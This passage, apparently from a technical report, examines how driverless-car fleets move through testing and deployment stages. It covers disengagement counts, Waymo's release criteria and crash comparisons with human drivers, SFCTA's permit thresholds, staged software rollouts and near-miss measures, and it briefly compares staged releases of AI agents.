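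San Francisco later provided a larger comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised cars from all companies together crashed about as often as human drivers. That combined rate did not show how the companies' cars would differ without safety drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than the supervised cars, and Cruise's had a significantly higher one.

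### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years, California's main public measure of a test fleet was its number of disengagements. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the DMV never meant the disengagement reports for comparing companies. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and test strategy, and the reports left out simulation, private roads and some driving outside the state.

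Companies can also differ in what they count as a disengagement. In the Phoenix data, fewer than 0.1 per cent of disengagements led to a simulated contact, so the 27 averted contacts imply at least 27,000 disengagements, or more than 4,000 per million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives 76 per million miles as the lowest rate any manufacturer achieved in California in 2019. Much of the difference is presumably because Waymo's Phoenix figure includes every switch out of automated mode, while California's includes only certain safety-related ones.

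Even with one definition of a disengagement, a change in the count is hard to interpret. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* distinguishes disengagements in which the driver takes over from those in which the car detects a fault or danger and hands over control. A car that gets better at detecting its own faults may disengage more often while becoming safer. The count also rises when a company sends its cars to difficult junctions to test a new component, and falls when they repeat an easy route.

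Some analysts nevertheless convert disengagements into crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) equates Waymo's rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles with a potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, which assumes that between 1 in 12 and 1 in 50 disengagements would have ended in a crash. In Phoenix, with the broader definition, the ratio was below 1 in 1,000. The ratio depends on how cautious the drivers are and what the company counts, so analysts can't apply one fleet's ratio to another. Individual disengagements are still useful because engineers can replay each one to look for a fault.

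### The first driverless rides

Once the safety driver is removed, engineers can see how the car handles problems without one, including whether it stops somewhere sensible when it can't determine how to proceed and how long it blocks a lane while waiting for help. The first passengers are often employees, who have agreed to the risk but may find it hard to refuse. Pedestrians and cyclists near the car are also exposed to risk, without having agreed to it.

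Employees are also unusually easy passengers. They know how the service works and want it to succeed, so they are less likely to leave a door open or panic when the car stops. The mileage is usually small too. Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles took 21 months, and even with no contacts they would have shown only that the rate was below about one contact per 22,000 miles.

Some "driverless" miles still involve a lot of human help. When Tesla began offering rides in Austin without a monitor in the car in January 2026, observers saw chase cars following the robotaxis, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. A chase car can bring help quickly, but it also shields the robotaxi from behind, where most of Waymo's actual contacts in Phoenix occurred. Miles driven with an escort are therefore weaker evidence about driving without one.

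### Public service and new places

In a public service, paying strangers share the risk with other road users, and exposure can grow quickly. Driverless-taxi trips in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). At that scale, a company can measure how often its cars have minor crashes, stop in traffic or get in the way of firefighters. Deaths and fleet-wide failures usually remain too rare to measure.

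An easier first stage is safer but provides less evidence about the next one, because some problems don't arise within its operating limits. Evening service in quiet residential districts, for example, keeps early risk low but provides no evidence about the morning school run.

Driving conditions can differ in a new city even when the written limits stay the same. Two cities may both have rain within the permitted range, but one may get far more of the heaviest rain allowed. A new road type can be a bigger change. For example, stopping in the lane may be much more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. Waymo began freeway service and later withdrew it.

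### Deciding when to move on

Companies have no common rule for when a stage has produced enough evidence. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. One described staggered releases with a mileage target for each phase. Another said it was hard to know how much road testing was enough to show that a system was mature. Some relied partly on engineering experience, and time and money also affected how much testing they did.

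Koopman and Wagner propose four conditions for release under what they call Positive Trust Balance:

- The company has tested and analysed the system as far as is reasonably practicable.
- It has followed sound engineering practice, including established safety standards for conventional software.
- It uses data from operation to find and fix problems, and responds to near misses as well as crashes.
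- It has a strong and open safety culture.

Koopman and Wagner do not accept immature methods in machine learning as an excuse for neglecting well-understood practices elsewhere. Their conditions include no numbers, so two companies with very different levels of risk could both claim to meet them. Confidence bootstrapping can help set the length of the next stage, but someone must first supply the prior confidence.

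Waymo has published more about its decisions than most companies have about theirs. In 2024, Loba, Graubohm and Maurer noted in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* that Waymo had not disclosed its requirements for removing safety drivers. In 2025, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues set out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*.

Six of the criteria concern how the car is likely to behave:

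- avoiding collisions that other road users start
- its predicted crash rate
- situations with a high potential for injury
- behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists
- obeying traffic rules
- not blocking traffic

Five more cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checking that the system meets its requirements, handling bugs, and tracking unresolved risks. The last covers monitoring in the field. To judge collision avoidance, Waymo can compare the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. Waymo predicts its crash rate by combining actual crashes with simulated ones, much as in the Phoenix study.

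A named person is responsible for each method and reports its results. A committee of senior staff then makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board approves an operating envelope along with the software, setting which new parts of the ODD the cars may use, how quickly the software spreads through the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how that mileage is divided among cities. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

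Favarò and colleagues do not publish Waymo's targets, arguing that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo examines but not how good the results must be. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked a release or led to restrictions on a fleet already in service. Waymo's staff make the release decision.

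### A permit with numerical thresholds

SFCTA has proposed a permit system in which the conditions for moving on would be public. It has five stages, and each allows more driving than the driverless stage before it:

| | Testing with driver | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars per 250,000 residents | 100 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Hours | All | Evening | Evening | Midday and evening | All |
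| Area | Few or no limits | Mainly low density | Mainly low density | Outside the urban core | Few or no limits |
| Top speed (mph) | 65 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
| Miles needed to enter | None | 2 million with driver | 1 million driverless | 2 million driverless | 5 million driverless |
| Most stops over 2 minutes per 100 million miles, to enter | None set | 500,000 | 167,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |

The required mileages are at least 20 times California's minimums for testing. SFCTA's crash limits are the same in every stage: 132 collisions with only property damage, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. They are placeholders based on national figures for human drivers.

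SFCTA tested the scheme on a simulated company called Omicron. After more than 2 million supervised miles without a crash, Omicron started its driverless pilot and soon had one collision, which damaged property but hurt nobody. It had driven only about 309,000 driverless miles, so its rate was 324 collisions per 100 million miles, well over the limit. The regulator put the company on provisional status until the rate fell below 132, which took several months of driving without another collision.

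A company whose true rate was exactly at the limit would have a one-in-three chance of at least one such collision in 309,000 miles, and any collision in the first 758,000 miles would put it over the limit. But a company with twice the permitted rate would have a 26 per cent chance of meeting this limit after a million miles. The limit on deaths is even weaker, because a fleet with ten times the death rate SFCTA allows would have about an even chance of driving 5 million miles without killing anyone.

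SFCTA says the scheme is mainly for managing risk, not for proving safety. The scheme lets the regulator consider the circumstances of a crash, which seems sensible because at these mileages an automatic rule would punish some good companies and promote some bad ones.

Stopping in traffic delayed Omicron the longest. It could have entered the last stage in October 2025, but had to wait until April 2027 because its cars made too many stops of more than two minutes. By then it had recorded 2,396 such stops, enough to estimate their rate to within about 4 per cent. With 18 property-damage collisions, the collision rate could be estimated only to within about 46 per cent. A threshold for a common event can therefore be much more reliable than one for a rare event, but frequent stops don't necessarily mean that a fleet injures more people.

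SFCTA had to use synthetic data because companies do not report everything the scheme needs. The simulation generated events from rates its designers had chosen, so it tests how the scheme records and tallies events but cannot show whether the scheme would detect a serious hidden defect in a fleet.

### Updating the software a few cars at a time

Every software update raises the same problem as the initial release, on a smaller scale. *Staged rollouts become safety evidence* (Sanghi, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which a company installs the update on a small group of vehicles, watches them for a set period, and moves to a larger group only if certain measurements stay within limits fixed in advance. Otherwise, the company pauses, sends out a correction or returns to the previous version. Sanghi, an engineer who works on industrial autonomous vehicles, notes that UN Regulation 156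 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates but does not prescribe a rollout pattern.

Testing an update on a small group of cars reveals common faults quickly but is unlikely to reveal rare ones. If a fleet has 2,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, and 20 of them run an update for a week, those 20 cover 21,000 miles. If the update causes a failure once in 10,000 miles on average, there is an 88 per cent chance of seeing it in that week. If the failure occurs once in a million miles, the chance is 2 per cent, and the company would have to run the 20 cars for 1,000 days to raise it to 95 per cent. With the update on every car, the rarer failure would occur about twice a week.

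If a fault affects only a hardware variant fitted to one car in 20, a first group of 20 randomly chosen cars has a 36 per cent chance of including none with that variant. A company that knows which variants it has can avoid this by putting some of each in the first group.

Engineers can learn more from a few cars if they measure something that every car produces all the time. Sanghi gives the example of an update that works correctly but slows the car's perception software. Some cars run short of processing time, and their software occasionally drops out or restarts. These failures look random across a whole fleet, but a rise in processing time can show up early in the first group of cars. Such measurements do not help with rare errors of judgement in strange traffic situations, so the company has to rely mostly on simulation and tests for those.

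### The paths of Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

Waymo spent many years in the early stages. It began road testing in 2009, made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015, and won approval for unrestricted paid service throughout San Francisco in 2023. By September 2026 it had driven more than 200 million rider-only miles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

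Tesla has moved through the public stages much faster. It opened its Austin service in June 2025, covering about 20 square miles, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it removed the monitor from a few cars, and later from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. By 2 December the Austin area had grown to 690 square miles, about 4.6 times the size of Waymo's area there, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026).

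A fleet can have a large service area and still do relatively little driving. In June, Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) cited city officials who counted roughly 50 Tesla robotaxis and more than 250 Waymo cars in Austin. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), relaying an Electrek report, says Tesla's cars mainly used low-speed routes and mostly avoided highways. Tesla said its cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, about a hundredth of Waymo's total. Teslarati's later figure of 10 million "autonomous" miles does not separate supervised from unsupervised driving.

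Tesla's unsupervised record is also recent. It reached 380,000 miles in late July and a million on 3 September, so about four-fifths of the total came from roughly two months in Texas and Florida. Tesla reported no "notable incidents" up to the July figure. Even if "notable incidents" included every crash a human driver would report, 380,000 miles without one would only support a crash rate below about one per 127,000 miles, and that upper limit is roughly four times the rate for American drivers.

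Tesla has also introduced a different vehicle, the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver cannot take over in the usual way. The company opened public Cybercab rides in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Much of Tesla's earlier experience came from the Model Y, and it applies to the Cybercab only to the extent that the two have similar sensors, braking and handling. Tesla had not said how many of its first million unsupervised miles came from each model or city.

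Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received permission for driverless testing in San Francisco in 2024. California's driverless test permit allows a company to carry members of the public but not to charge them. In September 2025, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority still listed Waymo as the only company licensed for commercial passenger service in the city.

### AI agents released in stages

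AI companies face a similar decision with agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused an internal deployment after incidents and later restored it with limited access. A taxi company does much the same when it suspends service and resumes it under tighter operating limits.

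Several lessons from driverless cars also apply to AI agents. A person who approves an agent's actions is like a safety driver, so a clean record under supervision may be weak evidence of how the agent would act alone. Copies of the same model share its defects, and a small group of early users will probably miss the rare defects.

An agent's use is much harder to measure than a car's, which can be counted in miles. Lin and colleagues argue that failure counts from any deployed AI system mean little without a definition of exposure, because a system with more users has more chances to fail. A company could measure an agent's exposure in tasks, hours or individual actions, and there is no agreed choice. One agent may take ten actions to finish a task and another ten thousand, so the agent with fewer failures per action could easily have more failures per task.

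An agent's work also changes faster than roads do. Most of the streets in Phoenix will be the same next year, but people may find new uses for an agent within weeks, and the company may give it new tools. A good record at correcting spreadsheets is weak evidence of how an agent will behave once it can also send emails and make payments.

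## Crash rates of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Most driverless fleets have driven too few miles, or publish too little data, for anyone to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo is the main exception. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. How much this figure should count in setting operating limits depends on how Waymo built the human benchmark (the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads) and on which kinds of driving the average includes.

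### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The comparison with human drivers therefore uses rates, and the first difficulty is making sure both rates measure the same thing.

For years Waymo had to report almost any contact to federal regulators, while human drivers often don't report minor damage such as a dented bumper. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mile per hour. Comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with police records of human crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is. Waymo therefore compares outcomes that both sets of records capture fairly well: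 any reported injury, airbag deployment, and "serious injury or worse", meaning the police recorded someone as incapacitated or killed.

The comparison must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that drives 100 miles and then collides with another car has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles is a rate of crashes, so the average vehicle is in a reported crash nearly twice as often as that.

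The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the true number is about 1.47 times the police count. Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to match, though this national estimate may not fit every city. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours human drivers in those comparisons.

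The human benchmark for a fleet should reflect where the fleet drives, because some streets are more dangerous than others and taxis go where their passengers are. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. A fleet that does three-fifths of its driving there should be compared with a benchmark of 4.4. Waymo (2025) makes this adjustment by dividing the map into cells of about half a square mile and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the fleet's mileage there. With data to July 2024, the weighting raised the benchmark for airbag-deployment crashes by 18 per cent and the benchmark for injury crashes by 29 per cent.

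Both adjustments to the injury benchmark improve Waymo's result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82 per cent reduction becomes about 74 per cent. If the weighting is also removed, and is assumed to still add 29 per cent to the benchmark, the reduction falls to about 66 per cent, which still means Waymo's cars were in about a third as many injury crashes as the benchmark.

Crash rates for both human drivers and driverless fleets leave out vehicles that were involved in a crash without making contact. Police databases do not list these vehicles, so Waymo excludes them from its own count. If a driverless car stops abruptly and the two cars behind it collide with each other but not with it, the crash does not count against the fleet.

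### From a count to a percentage

In an example Waymo gives from earlier in its record, its cars had driven 71.1 million miles and been in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. At the human benchmark of 1.649 such crashes per million miles, human drivers would have been in about 117 (71.1 × 1.649) over the same distance. Waymo's count was 71 per cent lower.

The count of 34 could easily have been somewhat higher or lower by chance. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, its 95 per cent interval runs from 23.5 to 47.5. Dividing both ends by 117 gives ratios of 0.20 and 0.41, which correspond to reductions of 80 and 59 per cent.

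The human benchmark in this example comes from 17.8 billion miles, about 250 times Waymo's distance, but nearly all of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from Waymo's smaller crash count. At the benchmark rate, 17.8 billion miles contain about 29,000 airbag crashes, enough to estimate the human rate to within about 1 per cent. Waymo's rate is based on only 34 crashes, so it is uncertain by about a third in either direction. Waymo repeated the calculation with hypothetical human records of different lengths. The difference remained statistically significant with only 10 million human miles, and beyond 100 million the extra miles hardly changed the uncertainty interval.

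### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo's researchers published their first comparison with human drivers when the fleet had driven 7.1 million rider-only miles. According to the summary in Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, the fleet had 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police. A second paper, at 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into eleven types and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Both papers passed peer review. Waymo now updates the figures on a public data hub.

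The hub gives percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply the expected and observed counts. For example, "55 fewer" serious crashes and a reduction of 94.82 per cent imply about 58 expected and 3 observed. The intervals below treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
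| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The 95 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes is the most impressive figure, but it is based on the fewest events. Waymo needs the police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If two more reports arrived and both recorded a serious injury, the reduction would fall to 91 per cent. The data would still support the conclusion that Waymo's cars are in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but the difference between 95 and 91 per cent should not influence anyone's decision.

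The figures for single cities are weaker still. By the same arithmetic, San Francisco had two of the three serious crashes and Phoenix had one, so the hub shows a 100 per cent reduction in the other three cities. In Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles. A fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none over that distance.

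The reductions differ greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark, and in 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 of these, compared with 169 expected.

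### Comparisons by outsiders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, took a different approach to the problem of unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged that 22 per cent were crashes a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

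This method needs no estimate of how many crashes people fail to report, but it relies on the researchers' judgement about company narratives that often lack detail. As a check on that judgement, they found that the reports mentioned the police in 68 per cent of the crashes they had judged reportable and in only 16 per cent of the others. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real*, complains that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The IIHS researchers agree, and think that reading every narrative will become impractical as fleets grow.

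Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. No other company publishes enough mileage data for the same calculation. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, but without its mileage these reports can't show whether its crash rate was high or low.

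The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. One likely reason is that, as Waymo points out, California police records miss many crashes that cause only property damage, so human drivers there look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that result is based on two crashes.

The choice of benchmark also matters a great deal in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's hub puts it at 6.71. In Phoenix the two figures are 1.33 and 1.95, and the correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference. After the same correction, the San Francisco figures still differ by a factor of 3.6. This is presumably mostly because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts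 where its cars do most of their driving. The two comparisons also cover different years. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers under either benchmark. The hub's rate for Waymo, 0.67, is about half the lower human rate, even though it includes injuries that nobody reported to the police.

The IIHS study covered 50 million miles, too few to show much about the less common types of crash. Three of Waymo's reportable crashes involved cyclists. That rate was 19 per cent above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62 per cent below the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo's hub, which covers over five times the mileage, now lists 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

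*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, by Chen and Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, uses Uber drivers as a closer human equivalent of a robotaxi. According to Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, the study compared Uber drivers, supervised test cars, driverless Waymo cars and driverless Cruise cars, all within San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars did better than the supervised cars, and Cruise's did worse. Because the two companies' results differed even though they ran the same kind of service in the same city, a good result for one fleet is poor evidence about another.

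*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. Jang, its only author, states no affiliation or source of funding. He used a language model to sort the crashes that companies reported to NHTSA into the categories of a national sample of police reports, and compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of driverless-car crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23 to 46 per cent of the share among human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19 to 56 per cent. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, while the two were equally common for human drivers.

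These results agree with Waymo's figures on intersections and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix of crash types cannot show that a fleet is safe. If a fleet had twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers, its mix would be the same. Jang also warns that the result for turns depends partly on how the language model sorted the crashes. In one check, he weighted the human crashes to match the fleets' driving conditions, and the data could not rule out that turning crashes were equally common among driverless cars and human drivers.

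### Insurance claims

Crash statistics don't account for fault, so a crash in which someone hits a Waymo car stopped at a red light counts the same as one in which the Waymo car runs the light. Liability claims come closer to measuring the harm a driver is responsible for, because a claimant has to argue that the other side owes compensation. They also avoid most of the problems with police reporting.

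Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, led two studies of insurance claims in collaboration with Waymo. Three of the first study's six authors also co-wrote Waymo's crash papers, so the studies are not independent, although Swiss Re has its own reasons to want accurate estimates of risk. Waymo reports that the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, found 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims.

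The second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang's paper on insurance pricing reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. These were 88 and 92 per cent below the human benchmark, which Swiss Re matched to the area by postcode. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. If those expected counts are exact, the 95 per cent intervals for the reductions are roughly 77 to 95 per cent for property damage and 71 to 99 per cent for injury.

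The study also compared Waymo with newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids. Drivers of these cars make fewer claims than average, but Waymo's claim rates were still 86 per cent lower for property damage and 90 per cent lower for injury. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains very little of the gap. The study's main drawback is that other researchers can seldom get insurers' data, so its results are harder to check than those from public crash reports.

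### What the mileage can support about deaths

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock would require a fleet to drive without a death. However, Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and it says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. This was encouraging but weak evidence. Human drivers in the same urban areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 50 million miles that Waymo had driven by then would produce an average of 1.1 fatal crashes, with a one-in-three chance of none.

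In the full record to June 2026, Waymo's cars were in at most three fatal crashes on surface streets, because the three crashes classed as serious include any that caused deaths. This limit leaves out any fatal crash for which Waymo had not obtained a police report. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. The record would support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers only if they had been in none or one. A fleet at the human rate would have a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer and a 15 per cent chance of three or fewer. The estimate of six is approximate because IIHS did not weight its rate by where Waymo's cars drive.

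The reduction in injury crashes does not establish that driverless fleets also have fewer fatal crashes, because a system could be very good at avoiding common low-speed collisions but no better than human drivers at avoiding rare, fatal high-speed ones.

### Company data, average drivers and changing software

Waymo's staff wrote the crash papers and run the data hub, and Waymo benefits from a good result. However, the law requires companies to file the underlying crash reports, NHTSA can investigate a company that leaves some out, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo made some of its October 2024 changes to the method in response to two readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, who had contacted the company. In that release, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added a few crashes to its total, and introduced the weighting by place, which raised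 the human benchmark.

Independent researchers still depend on Waymo for mileage figures and on the companies' own descriptions of their crashes. IIHS took the mileage from Waymo's publications, and no national rule requires companies to report it. Waymo would have had to overstate it about threefold to erase the 68 per cent difference that IIHS found, which seems unlikely. Jang looked at 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. His language model, given only the company's narrative of each crash, identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in 7. IIHS is not entirely separate from Waymo either, since Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist of good practice for such studies, but it would be hard to explain a difference as large as the one IIHS found by shared views about method.

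Critics also object that the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating such an average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that the average describes the driving its cars would replace, and that nobody knows how many miles drunk or distracted people drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Both points are fair. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating whether a robotaxi service reduces injuries today, but a regulator deciding what to require of a machine might reasonably expect more. If leaving out impaired and distracted drivers halved the human rate, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 64 per cent.

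Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of these 31, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of crashes with someone aboard. Jang attributes about 42 per cent of the difference in injury share between driverless and human crashes to empty cars. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars alone don't explain the overall reduction, since a car that crashed as often as people do would set off airbags about as often too.

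The hardest objection to answer is that the fleet's software keeps changing. The hub combines all rider-only miles since 2020, although recent versions account for most of them because the fleet has grown quickly. According to Waymo (2026), the total to the end of March was about 220 million miles, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million more in the next three months. Waymo argues that dividing the record by software version would leave too few crashes in each part, and that its safety case justifies each release, rather than the crash rate.

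Such an average could miss a rise in serious crashes, as the hub's own rates show. At those rates, Waymo would expect about 11 injury crashes and 0.2 serious ones in the roughly 17 million miles it drives each month. If a bad release doubled both rates, the company would see about 23 injury crashes that month and would probably notice, but it would have a 69 per cent chance of seeing no serious crash. A release that made only serious crashes more likely could therefore run for months without affecting the published figures.

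Insurers face the same difficulty when they set prices. Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in the insured risk. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, his model gives a city's own record a weight of only 12 to 46 per cent and takes the rest of the estimate from the combined record.

### Conditions the average leaves out

The comparison covers only surface streets, for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025 but says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare. The 82 per cent reduction is therefore not evidence about freeways, and there is reason to doubt it would carry over to them, because nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo avoided would have been collisions between vehicles at intersections, and freeways have no ordinary intersections.

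In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that the California DMV had barred Waymo from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after the company's cars entered a closed construction zone. Waymo said these incidents caused no injuries or collisions. If so, they would not have changed the hub's crash rates even if the hub had included freeways.

Other driving conditions are missing from the data or scarce in it. None of the five places has much snow, so neither Waymo's record nor the benchmark covers driving in it. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. In the IIHS data, 41 per cent of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, against 27 per cent for human drivers. Without mileage for each condition, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars are worse at night or just drive more at night.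 The same problem applies to speed, since at least a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 miles per hour and none of Waymo's did.

A difficult condition that is rare in the record has almost no effect on the average. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, half a million of them in dense fog. Human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in clear conditions and 10 in fog. The fleet has 0.6 in clear conditions and 30 in fog, where its perception is poor.

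| | Miles | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Fleet's injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99.5 million | 398 | 60 |
| Dense fog | 0.5 million | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 million | 403 | 75 |

Overall, the fleet has 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to Waymo's real figure, but in fog it has three times as many as they do. If one injury crash in 20 is serious, the expected number of serious crashes in fog is only 0.75, and there is a 47 per cent chance that the fleet has had none.

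Suppose the company uses the 81 per cent figure to justify moving to a city where a fifth of all driving is in fog. Over 100 million miles there, human drivers would have 520 injury crashes and the same cars would have 648, which is 25 per cent more despite the fleet's excellent average.

Keeping the cars parked in fog would reduce the company's mileage by half a per cent and prevent a fifth of its injury crashes. Even if human drivers took over all of those miles and had five injury crashes, there would be ten fewer in total. If the company's log recorded fog, the company could find the problem without a human benchmark by comparing its own rates of about one injury crash every 33,000 miles in fog and one every 1.7 million miles in clear conditions.

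## Near misses, warning indicators and the restrictions they trigger

In the fog example, the company could find the problem in its own log, but only after 15 injury crashes. A real fleet might take a long time to record even a few. At its current mileage and average crash rate, Waymo would expect one injury crash every nine months in a condition that makes up 1 per cent of its driving. If its cars were five times as dangerous in that condition, it would expect about one every two months, and a fleet a tenth of the size with the same raised crash rate would expect one every year and a half.

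Companies therefore look for events that are more common than crashes, do less harm and have similar causes. One such event is a near miss, in which no crash occurs but the margin is small by a stated measure.

### Measuring the margin

The most familiar measure is time to collision. If a car is catching up with the vehicle ahead and both keep their present speeds, then

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed.

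Suppose a driverless car travelling at 13 metres per second (29 miles per hour) is 10 metres behind a van travelling at 5 metres per second. The closing speed is 8 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.25 seconds. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold, so this encounter would count as a near miss. If the van is also braking at 2 metres per second squared, the time to collision falls to 1.10 seconds.

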